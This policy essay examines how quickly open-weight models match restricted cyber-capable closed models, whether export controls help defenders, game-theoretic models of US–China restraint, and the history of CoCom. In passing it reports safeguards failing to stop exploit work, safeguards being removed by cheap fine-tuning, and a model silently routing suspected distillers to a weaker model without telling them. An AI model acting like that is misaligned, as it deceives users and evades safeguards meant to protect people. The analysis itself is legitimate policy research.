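Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the network. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off to compare maximum ability. The public versions of those models would have refused much of the work, so for an attacker with no special access, the gap between them and Kimi K3 is smaller than these scores suggest.

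The institutes called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of tests, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score had a wide margin of error because it came from ExploitBench alone. The Last Ones is also a deliberately weak network. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

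### Why estimates of the lag differ

Researchers measure the lag between closed and open-weight models by finding when a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) did this for GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, the model matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, which require a long chain of steps, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. The institute trusts the second comparison less because it has fewer networks than tasks. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

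In October the research group Epoch AI reported a figure at the upper end of this range. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3, by then the top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, scored as high as the best closed model had six to seven months earlier.

The lag in general capability looks shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this with an index that combines many kinds of tests. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

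Part of the difference comes from the date of measurement. Raschka's figure was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The two estimates also concern different models, since Epoch published its figure before those weights were available. Raschka compares open-weight models only with closed models that the public can use, whereas Epoch's cyber index also covers Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld. Including restricted models moves the frontier forward and so lengthens the lag.

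The lag also depends on the subject. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months on Epoch's own general index in the first part of 2026, which is still well short of Epoch's cyber figure. Kimi K3, for example, came third on one general index, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, yet completed none of the exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. This would make sense if the model being distilled had cyber filters, because the model trained on its answers learns only from the answers it gives.

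However, cyber skills do not always arrive last. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar to a closed model from February 2026 in cybersecurity, but to one from December 2025 overall, so its lag was two months shorter in cybersecurity than overall. Z.ai then deliberately trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks. The order in which skills arrive seems to depend on what each developer prioritizes, so a government can't count on having a few extra months before cyber capabilities spread.

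These estimates can be checked against two actual windows. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 brought the kind of capability Anthropic had restricted in Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai's two-week delay ended on about 28 August, 143 days later. The second window began on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the open-weight model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Its weights had been available since 4 November, 148 days after the Mythos 5 launch. Both windows lasted just under five months. In the second, the American export-control order kept even approved institutions from using Mythos 5 for two weeks, almost a tenth of the window.

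By November there were closed models stronger than Mythos 5, so defenders with access to them still had an advantage. Each new model gives those defenders another period of advantage, but the earlier period ends anyway, and any software not repaired by then is exposed to anyone with the necessary hardware.

### What a window is worth

As an illustration, assume that organisations patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every three months. After *t* months, they have patched a share of 1 − (1/2)^(*t*/3) of the systems that were vulnerable at the start. The table applies this formula to the middle of Epoch's range, Raschka's three months, and the eight weeks between the starts of the first and second rounds of Project Glasswing.

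| Window | Defenders start | Time to patch | Share protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | At once | 6.5 months | 78% |
| 6.5 months | Four months late | 2.5 months | 44% |
| 3 months | At once | 3 months | 50% |
| 3 months | Four months late | None | 0% |
| Mythos Preview, 4.7 months | First round, 7 April | 4.7 months | 66% |
| Mythos Preview, 4.7 months | Second round, 2 June | 2.9 months | 48% |

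A country admitted four months into the longer window does worse than one admitted at the start of the shorter window, so the date of admission can matter more to dependent states than the length of the restriction. If the restriction lasted three months, an agreement that took four months to process each request would be useless to them.

The example overstates the harm of late access in one respect. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a Portuguese hospital can install the patch without using the model that found the flaw. Late access does more harm where a country relies on its own software, such as the control systems of a national railway, which no early partner had a reason to examine.

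It is too optimistic, however, about how quickly flaws are fixed. At the assumed rate, Glasswing's partners and the maintainers they alerted would have fixed 29 per cent of the flaws in the first six weeks, but the Cloud Security Alliance could confirm patches for only about 6 per cent of those disclosed to open-source projects. If that pace had continued, fixing half would have taken well over a year, and a window of 6.5 months would have protected about 24 per cent. The true pace was probably faster, because many of those flaws had been disclosed only days or weeks before the count. But the count also excluded the time users take to install patches.

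The delay between fixing a flaw and getting the update to users has become more dangerous. Open-source projects often publish the corrected code before the update reaches users, and the correction shows where the flaw was. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Once a capable model is freely available, a published fix can therefore help attackers until users receive the update.

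The formula depends only on the ratio of the window to the patching time. Halving the patching time therefore protects as many systems as doubling the window, and a government can work on patching in its own country without anyone else's agreement.

### Whether restricting models makes anyone safer

Some critics think restriction does more harm than good. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) notes that few countries have the computing power to train or host a leading model, so open weights are one of the few ways most of the world can run advanced AI independently. He argues that if governments restrict these models without offering an alternative, demand moves to unapproved tools, smuggled hardware and suppliers outside Western regulation, where nobody can observe it. He cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million of advanced chips, and a survey in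 which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that their staff used prohibited AI tools.

Gomes adds that closed models are not inherently safe. Researchers have used a developer's fine-tuning service to remove a closed model's safeguards, with ten examples and for less than 20 cents. He would allow wide distribution of model weights and build the controls into the chips that run the models.

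His evidence shows that people get around restrictions, but not quite that restrictions make things worse. Office workers' use of forbidden chatbots is little evidence of how criminals looking for exploits will behave. The British cyber agency's finding that attackers now use open-weight models and illegal resellers fits his prediction better, though it also shows that they depended on having those alternatives. His argument is also aimed at restriction "without governed alternatives". A scheme that gives foreign hospitals and utilities access after a check is such an alternative, so his objection weakens as the scheme grows.

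When it launched GLM-5.3, Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams need advanced tools as much as the large companies that closed developers select for access. Hugging Face, for example, used open-weight models to fend off OpenAI's agents in July.

The usual reply is that even a short delay helps, because defenders can use it to make lasting repairs. Anthropic points to the flaws that Glasswing's partners found before attackers had a similar model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubted that the delay had mattered much. About a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos's weights had been released in April, because little seemed to have changed since everyone got access to an equivalent model.

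A run of critical vulnerability disclosures that some called "Black October" followed, along with reports of overstretched emergency teams. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept to his view but admitted that he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He noted that a working exploit is only one step in an attack, and that a surge of disclosures is partly a sign that defenders are doing their job.

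His original test could not have settled whether the restriction was needed. Defenders had been repairing software with Mythos Preview for almost five months by the time GLM-5.3 arrived, so a quiet September would be expected whether the restriction had worked or had been unnecessary. The figures support a modest version of the reply, that a few months' delay helps defenders who can start early and patch quickly but does little for those who can't.

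### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

This argument became political in July 2026 with Kimi K3. Moonshot, the model's developer, had a commercial reason to give the weights away. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that demand exceeded the company's computing capacity within three days and that it stopped taking new subscriptions. With the weights public, other companies could run the model on their own machines and spread it much further than Moonshot could. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism". OpenAI also had a commercial interest, because it sells access to closed models.

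Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports in its September edition that Washington "debated a ban and declined it" for open models in the weeks after the first edition appeared in July. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its account is consistent with the White House's testing framework, which excludes open models. GLM-5.3 revived the dispute in mid-August, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with cyber skills close to those of the best models.

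The security case for a ban is that a published model cannot be recalled and these models' safeguards barely work. But a ban in the United States would mainly bind American companies and the services that host models there. It could slow a Chinese developer's growth and perhaps make publishing less attractive. It would not remove copies held by attackers in other countries, and it would deprive American defenders of a tool that Hugging Face had just needed.

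Allied governments would also have reason to worry. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models to dependent states as insurance against losing access to American ones, but warn that this insurance is more politically exposed than most people assume. A company that already had a capable model on its own servers in June could keep working when Fable and Mythos became unavailable. If Washington pressed its allies to give up Chinese models, it would have to offer them more dependable access to American ones.

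Raschka's figures allow a rough estimate of how much Chinese open-weight releases shorten the control window. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If no Chinese developer had published its weights, the general lag would have been nearly three months longer. At the illustrative patching rate, that would raise the share of protected systems from about half to about three quarters. An American ban could not have achieved this, because Chinese developers decide whether to publish their weights. The export controls proposed in October would give the Chinese government a say in that decision.

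## The case for and against an agreement, and what each state stands to gain

Both control windows of 2026 ended when a developer in another country published a comparable model. The United States could not have prevented that by restricting its own companies, which is the main reason to want an agreement between states. The case against one is mostly that restrictions have drawbacks even when they work.

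### What common rules could add

An attacker needs only one supplier, so if four developers vet their users and a fifth does not, the attacker will go to the fifth, and vetting by the other four will mainly inconvenience honest customers. Just Security argues that safeguards can work only if every model with a dangerous new capability has them, including Chinese open-weight models, and that this will take both regulation and negotiation.

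Common rules could also keep one state from profiting when another restricts access. Competitors moved quickly while Anthropic's models were offline in June. *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) described an opening for Chinese companies seeking customers abroad. Four days later, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing were presenting new models as alternatives to the banned ones. Under a no-undercut rule, a state promises to consult another member before approving a sale that member has refused. This would have given Japan and the United States a reason to talk before a Japanese company filled the gap, but it would not have affected 360 Security unless China had also joined.

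An agreement would make access more predictable for defenders. ORF Middle East reports that in April, Germany's central bank publicly asked for European access to Mythos, and India's finance minister called an emergency meeting with the country's central bank and payments operator. There were no published criteria for either country to meet. G7 leaders later discussed "trusted partners" access to American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. If the criteria were agreed in advance, a Spanish power company could pass its checks before a model came out and start work on the day of release.

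These benefits depend on different countries taking part. The United States could provide most of the predictability alone by publishing its own criteria, and an agreement would add only some protection against a sudden change in US policy. But an agreement could not close off access through a permissive supplier unless China joined.

### Four objections and their replies

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes a broad case against American export controls and limited releases. Most of it would also apply to international versions of these restrictions.

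Its main worry is that control over AI is concentrated in a few companies and US agencies, which may then use it for other purposes. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the model redirected suspected distillation attempts to a weaker model without telling the user, although it announced every other downgrade. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days later. The Stimson Center shares the concern that safety tools such as the June export-control order can be used to discipline a disobedient company. RUSI adds that a classified threshold determines which models the US government previews, which removes the question of access from open political debate.

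Supporters of an agreement can reply that power is already concentrated without one. A private company chose the first users of Mythos, and a cabinet secretary cut off the foreign ones. Several governments acting together could publish their criteria and let rejected applicants, such as hospitals, appeal. Gomes would have regional organisations such as the African Union or ASEAN carry out compliance checks, so that rich countries did not do them all. But this reply applies only to an agreement with such provisions. If allied agencies just shared a secret list, more governments would hold the power, and outsiders would find it no easier to challenge. Established developers would also benefit, because any newcomer would have to match their vetting departments.

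The Stimson Center also fears that governments will spend money and attention on denying access instead of repairing software. It points out that the administration that restricted Mythos proposed cutting $700 million for 2027 from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American civilian networks. The proposed cut shows that defence had a low priority, but not that the money went to restricting models. Vetting costs a government little because the companies do most of it, and Anthropic's $100 million in usage credits paid for finding flaws even while access was restricted.

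Rosen and Covino support limited access in *After Mythos*, but they argue that it helps defenders only if agencies also share information fast enough for defenders to patch in time. An agreement could require members to pay for repairs in return for early access.

A third objection is that restrictions slow down the defenders they are supposed to help. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, Matthew Ferren, a former Pentagon cyber strategist, argues for giving cyber-capable models to as many defenders as possible, even if some malicious users get them too. He compares this to open-source software and bug bounties (rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws), which both expose weaknesses but make everyone safer in the end.

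The comparison holds only if someone repairs the flaws. Project Glasswing found them faster than volunteer maintainers could fix them, so having more people look for flaws would at first mainly help organisations that can repair their own software. Ferren accepts targeted limits on China and asks for restriction decisions to be transparent and consistent. His objection to the June order is therefore strong, but it is much weaker against a scheme that gives defenders access quickly under known rules.

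The last objection is that fixed rules become outdated as models change. A treaty that named Mythos Preview in April would have been useless by the end of August, when anyone could download a similar model. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, but does not accept restriction as a lasting policy. Negotiators could partly address the objection by restricting a level of capability, measured by an agreed test, and ending the restriction once an open-weight model reaches that level. Gomes proposes chips with built-in rules that a group of states could update. Either way, members would have to agree on a new test every few months, which is fast for diplomacy.

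Even a well-designed agreement may last only a limited time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower. Each country's stock of computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that secretly resumed work would catch up sooner, leaving the leader less time to respond. In the paper's main example, both countries have reason to cooperate for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These figures depend on assumed inputs, and a halt to development is far more demanding for states than a rule on access, but shrinking response time would probably be a problem for both.

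### Goods that depend on the weakest contributor

Even if states should restrict access to powerful hacking models, whether they do depends on what each stands to gain. Keeping such a model from criminals is a public good, because it also protects countries that did nothing to help, and one country's protection leaves no less for the others. The standard prediction in economics is that states will provide too little of a public good, because each waits for others to provide it.

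Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that how serious underprovision is depends on how contributions combine. Often they add up. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. Hirshleifer found that underprovision is mildest under the weakest-link rule, because someone who contributes too little loses the benefit along with everyone else. It is worst under the best-shot rule, because someone who leaves the work to others still benefits from it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed the pattern in experiments.

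In *Why cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett applies the idea to states, separating goods that one country can supply from those that need every country. *Book Review* (Anomaly, 2009) repeats some of his examples: one country could build a system to deflect an asteroid, but one country that fails to control polio can prevent its eradication.

Keeping a capability away from attackers is more like eradicating polio, since one permissive supplier of a comparable model can undo everyone else's restraint. Repairing software is closer to deflecting an asteroid, because one country's work can protect the others if they install the same patch. Governments therefore have a reason to let others pay for finding flaws, but much less reason to rely on others to restrict access.

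Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, a paper on computer security, found that when protection depends on the weakest link, the party with the lowest benefit relative to its cost determines the level of protection. Protection also tends to fall as the number of parties rises. Having only two producer states is therefore fairly favourable, and a third country with comparable models would make restraint harder.

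### A game between two producers

One state's restriction usually has some benefit even if the other state does not follow. A simple game shows how much depends on the size of this benefit. Suppose the United States and China each have a developer about to finish a comparable cyber-capable model, and each government either restricts its developer's model or allows its release.

Let S be the security gain to each state if both restrict, and c the cost of restricting. If only one restricts, both states still get a share of the security gain, a, which lies between 0 and 1. The state that releases also wins a market worth g. The payoffs are then:

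- Both release: each gets 0.
- Both restrict: each gets S − c.
- Only one restricts: it gets aS − c, and the other gets aS + g.

If a government expects the other to release, it does better by restricting when aS > c. If it expects the other to restrict, it does better by restricting too when (1 − a)S > c + g. In a pure weakest-link case, a would be 0 because restraint by one state alone would achieve nothing, while in a pure best-shot case a would be 1.

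The table uses an illustrative value of 2 for both c and g. Nobody has measured any of the four quantities, and only their relative sizes matter.

| S | a | Both restrict | Restrict alone | Release alone | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 8 | 1 | 5 | Each restricts unprompted |
| 10 | 0.1 | 8 | −1 | 3 | Each restricts only if assured that the other will |
| 10 | 0.7 | 8 | 5 | 9 | One restricts and the other free-rides |
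| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | −1.7 | 2.3 | Both release, though both would gain from restricting |

When S is 10 and a is 0.3, each government gains from restricting access whether or not the other does. They don't need a binding agreement, though comparing tests and warning each other of new dangers would still help. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends this kind of "parallel" action and cites the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each side already wanted this for its own reasons, so they had to negotiate only the timing and setting of the announcement.

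If *a* falls to 0.1, a state that restricts alone loses more than it gains, but each state still prefers restricting together (8) to releasing while the other restricts (3). Game theorists call this a stag hunt or assurance game. The agreement can work without penalties if each state has good evidence that the other is restricting. With these numbers, a government should restrict if it sees more than a one-in-six chance that the other will. If the market prize, *g*, were 6 instead of 2, that chance would have to be more than one in two.

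One government could also restrict its model first. Once China saw that the United States had done so, China's best response would be to restrict its own model. Going first carries little risk with a closed model, because the government can lift the restriction if the other government does not follow.

When a is 0.7, one state's restriction gives both of them most of the security. Each would like the other to be the one that restricts, as in the game of chicken. A state that publishes open weights has an advantage because it cannot take them back, so the other must restrict alone or get nothing. The states could solve this by sharing the burden. The free-rider would give up only 1 by joining, and the other state would gain 3. If the other state gave it a trade concession worth 2, both would be better off than before.

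The last row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each government does better by releasing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0 when they could have had 1. A state that breaks a promise to restrict gets 2.3 if the other keeps it, so the agreement has to detect and punish violations. A penalty of 1.5 for releasing while the other restricts would cut that payoff to 0.8, which is less than the 1 from joint restraint. Each side would still need assurance that the other would restrict. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) similarly conclude in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that linking trade to climate cooperation at best creates a coordination game.

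The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used trade sanctions in this way. The sanctions covered the chemicals and products containing them, and they hurt countries outside the treaty more as more countries signed. Anomaly cautions that the treaty also had an easier task than climate agreements because cheap substitutes for the chemicals existed.

Repetition can replace a formal penalty, since each new generation of models is another round of the game. If one violation ended cooperation for good, the violator would gain 1.3 at once and lose 1 in every later round. A government would then benefit from keeping the agreement if it values each round at least 57 per cent as much as the one before.

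Negotiators can also reduce the temptation to defect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of rules built into AI chips, judges agreements by how little it expects the first defector to gain in the race. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are optimistic that outsiders could verify and audit limits on the development and release of advanced models.

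Observers disagree about which game from game theory describes AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. Restricting a cyber-capable model has elements of both games.

### Where the United States and China might stand

The security gain, S, measures only what a state gains from the delay. If a window lasts five months and a country patches slowly, S is small however dangerous the model is. S can therefore be smaller than warnings about the models suggest. The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports one such warning, made in June by the intelligence-sharing partners Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, that the best models could overcome current cybersecurity know-how within months.

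When a is 0.1, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once S exceeds about 4.4. A government that patches faster benefits more from the same window, so it has more reason to keep an agreement. Patching and restriction therefore compete less than the Stimson Center suggests.

Most of the evidence suggests that *a* is low. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that during the June shutdown, Chinese models could reportedly do most of what Fable 5 did, so users had a supply that American controls could not reach. Attackers' use of open-weight models and illegal resellers also suggests a low figure. But *a* changes over time. No open-weight model matched Mythos Preview between April and August, so American restriction alone probably secured a large share of the benefit. That share then fell as Chinese developers caught up. With *S* at 10, the two governments could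 begin in the game of chicken, pass through a period in which each would restrict unprompted, and end up needing assurance, all within the life of one model.

Restricting models would probably cost China more than the United States. American developers sell a filtered version of a restricted model to the public, so they lose only part of the market. Chinese developers publish almost all their models, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see pressure against this as a hidden attempt to hold China back. Suppose that S is 10, a is 0.1 and restricting costs China 8 instead of 2. China would get 2 from joint restraint and 3 from releasing while the United States restricted, so it would release. The United States would get 8 from joint restraint, so it could offer China a concession worth slightly more than 1, enough to make restraint China's better option, and still benefit.

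China has considered restricting foreign access to its top AI models without any agreement with Washington. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that officials discussed restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai before July. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) describes risks either way. Cutting off foreign users could badly damage Chinese companies that are winning customers with cheap, adequate models. If access stays open, Americans without access to the best American models could use a powerful Chinese open-weight model to attack China, or someone could use it to attack a third country, which might then blame Beijing.

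China's behaviour so far is weak evidence of how it values S. It looks like the behaviour of a state that would restrict access unprompted, but Beijing may instead want to keep valuable technology at home. The second explanation fits its October draft better, because the draft leaves remote use by foreigners unrestricted.

The present case seems closest to the two rows with a low a, and the size of S decides between them. Comparing the number of serious attacks before and after GLM-5.3's weights were released in August could give better evidence. If attacks rose sharply, S is large. If attackers switched to GLM-5.3 from other models, a is low. The number of foreign customers who returned to Anthropic after 1 July would help to estimate g, and the income Chinese developers lose by delaying publication would help to estimate c.

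### When a state minds falling behind

This section has so far assumed that each government cares only about its own payoff. Joseph Grieco, a realist political scientist, rejected that assumption in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). No authority above states can protect them from each other, so each must worry that a partner that gains more will later become a threat. Grieco argued that a state will refuse even an arrangement that makes it much better off if it expects its partner to gain more.

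He proposed a formula in which a state's utility equals its own payoff minus k times the amount by which the other state's payoff exceeds its own, where k measures how much the state minds the gap. In the game above, a state that restricts alone always ends up c + g behind, which is 4 with these numbers.

The effect of k can be large. With S at 10 and a at 0.3, both governments restrict unprompted if k is 0. If k is 0.5, the value of restricting alone falls from 1 to −1 and the value of releasing alone rises from 5 to 7, so each state needs assurance that the other will also restrict. If k is 1, releasing alone is worth 9, more than the 8 from restricting together, and the states face a prisoner's dilemma even though S and a are unchanged.

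Rivalry can also make an agreement worthless to one side even when both comply. Suppose joint restriction were worth 8 to the United States and only 4 to China, perhaps because American defenders had better models to work with. If China's k were 1, it would value the agreement at 0 and do no worse without it.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, showed that Grieco's formula does not match the rule it is supposed to express. Under Grieco's rule, a state that gains 25 while its partner gains 60 should refuse. But with a k of 0.7, the formula gives 0.5, which is positive, so the state should accept. Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignores what happens if the state refuses. A country may dislike an alliance that benefits its partner more and still join because a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. Criminals who attack both American and Chinese hospitals are a less dangerous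 common enemy, but they still make going without an agreement less attractive to both governments.

### What the game leaves out

Firms, not governments, release models, and they weigh the costs and benefits differently. A developer that restricts its model bears much of the cost, c, while most of the benefit, S, goes to other people. Moonshot's commercial reasons for publishing Kimi K3 would have been the same whatever Beijing thought about security. A government may therefore want to restrict models but fail to make its companies do so. Trivium China notes that in July Chinese regulators had no standard procedure for blocking a model before release.

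Elections lead governments to count their gains over a shorter period. The US government announced in May 2025 that it would abandon a four-month-old control on model weights. A president who expects to leave office before the next round may value it at less than the 57 per cent needed for cooperation in the example, and the other side knows this. Chinese leaders face no competitive elections, but they would still have to judge whether an American promise will outlast the president who made it.

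Dependent states are affected by the outcome of the game but have no move in it. Their interests also differ. ORF Middle East contrasts the German central bank, which wanted access to Mythos, with the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, which warned that uncontrolled availability would be a "systemic risk". Dependent states have some influence as customers, because they decide how large g is. If they refused to buy from a country that undercut a restriction, that country would gain little, but this would only work if many of them acted together. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together.

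Finally, governments may misjudge the payoffs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calculates cost thresholds at which a moratorium on superintelligence would serve states' own interests. Near such a threshold, a small disagreement about the facts can change whether a government wants to comply. If a is 0.1, a government that estimates S at 5 will want to keep the agreement as long as its partner does, but a partner that estimates S at 4 will want to cheat. Both estimates could be sincere. In June, the White House and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous even a single jailbreak was.

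## What made multilateral export-control regimes work or fail

States have restricted technology together before, including technology that their own companies wanted to sell. Western governments did so against the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994, and today four multilateral regimes cover nuclear, chemical and biological, missile and conventional military technology. In such a regime, states use their national laws to control a shared list of goods or technologies. None of these arrangements has been a treaty, so each has depended on how well a few practical parts worked.

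### The working parts of a regime

If a Dutch company wants to sell a precision lathe to a buyer its government distrusts, it can check the regime's shared list, which includes technical thresholds, to see whether it needs a licence. The Dutch government, not the regime, grants or refuses that licence under Dutch law. Governments copy the shared lists closely into their national ones. In the UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025), a letter beneath an entry identifies the regime it came from.

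A decision rule determines how members change the control list and, in some regimes, whether they can block one another's sales. If the Dutch government refuses a licence to export a lathe, it tells the other members so that Italy, for example, does not unknowingly approve the sale of the same lathe to that buyer. Under a no-undercut rule, Italy would also have to consult the Netherlands before approving the sale. Each member enforces the controls through its own customs officers, police and courts.

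### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

The United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union and its partners. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that NATO decided in the early 1950s to rely on better equipment as a "force multiplier", which gave its members a lasting reason to guard their technology. CoCom eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and most NATO countries.

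CoCom was a gentlemen's agreement whose members met secretly in Paris, partly to protect their governments from political opposition at home. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes a secretariat of about a dozen people that had a budget of roughly $500,000 a year and no computer until 1976. CoCom kept separate lists for atomic energy, munitions and dual-use goods.

A CoCom member that wanted to sell a sensitive listed item to the Soviet bloc had to ask the others for an exception, and a single objection blocked it. The committee had 18 days to decide, plus two weeks if it failed to agree the first time. A sale that one member vetoed was off limits to all of them, so CoCom did not need a separate no-undercut rule. Members could decide for themselves whether to sell items on the less sensitive half of the dual-use list.

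In practice, each government chose which sales to submit to CoCom, and CoCom could not punish a government for failing to submit one. In 1976 the American company Cyril Bath applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington first refused, then changed its mind on grounds of foreign availability, because the Soviets could get comparable presses from France, and asked CoCom for an exception. France had already exported such presses to the Soviet Union without seeking approval, but would not admit it, so CoCom rejected the American request and Cyril Bath lost the sale.

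The United States made up for some of this weakness with its own leverage. Under the Battle Act of 1951, it could cut off aid to any country that allowed strategic goods to reach the Soviet bloc. It was also the only member to control re-exports, so a foreign company could need an American licence to export a product containing American parts. Several allies considered this an infringement of their sovereignty.

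Historians disagree about how much CoCom achieved. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) points out that the Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for four decades. CoCom may still have helped to preserve the Western lead. In 1978 the former head of the Pentagon's export-control effort estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to a lead of two to five years. A few years later the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom essentially worked, although officials at the time complained that it did not.

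Lind and Mastanduno attribute much of the controls' effect to the Soviet economy, which was bad at using the technology it bought or stole. Chinese companies are good at using such technology, so the same controls would probably delay China less today. Even the lower estimate of the Soviet delay, two years, is about five times as long as either of the 2026 control windows.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

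The best-known breach of CoCom's controls began after a spy ring run by John Walker, an American who sold navy secrets to Moscow, revealed that the United States could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. The Soviet Union then looked in the West for machines that could cut quieter propeller blades. According to Wrubel, in early 1980 a Soviet trade organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with a Moscow office. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba.

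Toshiba Machine supplied large milling machines that could move a cutting tool along nine axes, which is needed to cut a propeller's complex curves. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the numerical controllers, the computers that steer the tool. CoCom's rules prohibited the sale, so Toshiba Machine described the equipment on its export application as a much simpler model.

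The export checks did not catch the sale. A former Wako Koeki employee reported it to CoCom in late 1985, but the Japanese authorities accepted Toshiba Machine's denial. The affair became a public scandal only in 1987, when American analysts connected the machines with advanced propellers on Soviet submarines. Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, so it is uncertain how much the sale contributed.

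Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. In 1988 Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. Japan tightened its export-control law, and nearly three years after the scandal the National Academies found that Japan was enforcing its controls far more rigorously than before.

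The investigations also found that Kongsberg was not an isolated case. *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown 2023) reports that from the early 1970s Kongsberg had worked with machine-tool makers in Britain, France, Germany and Italy to supply the Soviets with potentially dangerous equipment. Those governments then investigated their own companies and found more offences. Wrubel adds that Washington had overlooked its allies' evasions until then because it feared that pressure would break up CoCom. The shared list and the veto had both covered the machines, but enforcement failed because it was left to governments that had little wish to catch their own exporters.

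### Why members cooperated at all

A common adversary was the main reason CoCom worked, but its members' interests still differed. Trade with the Soviet bloc made up 1.7 per cent of American exports in the early 1980s and 2 to 6 per cent of the trade of the larger European countries. The United States therefore wanted a longer control list than its allies did. Of the 214 categories on its national list, only 124 were also on CoCom's.

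In *Economic Containment* (1992), Mastanduno argued that CoCom worked best when the United States led by example, keeping the control list short and complying strictly itself. During the 1970s Washington requested more exceptions than any other member, and discipline weakened. Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), which compared many cases of economic sanctions, found that other states join more readily when the leading state accepts significant costs itself and when an international institution is involved, because both make that state's commitment more credible.

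The June 2026 order against Anthropic fits only half of Martin's description. An American company bore a heavy cost, but Washington consulted no institution and withdrew the order after 18 days. An ally that had matched the order would have repealed its own rule almost as soon as it passed.

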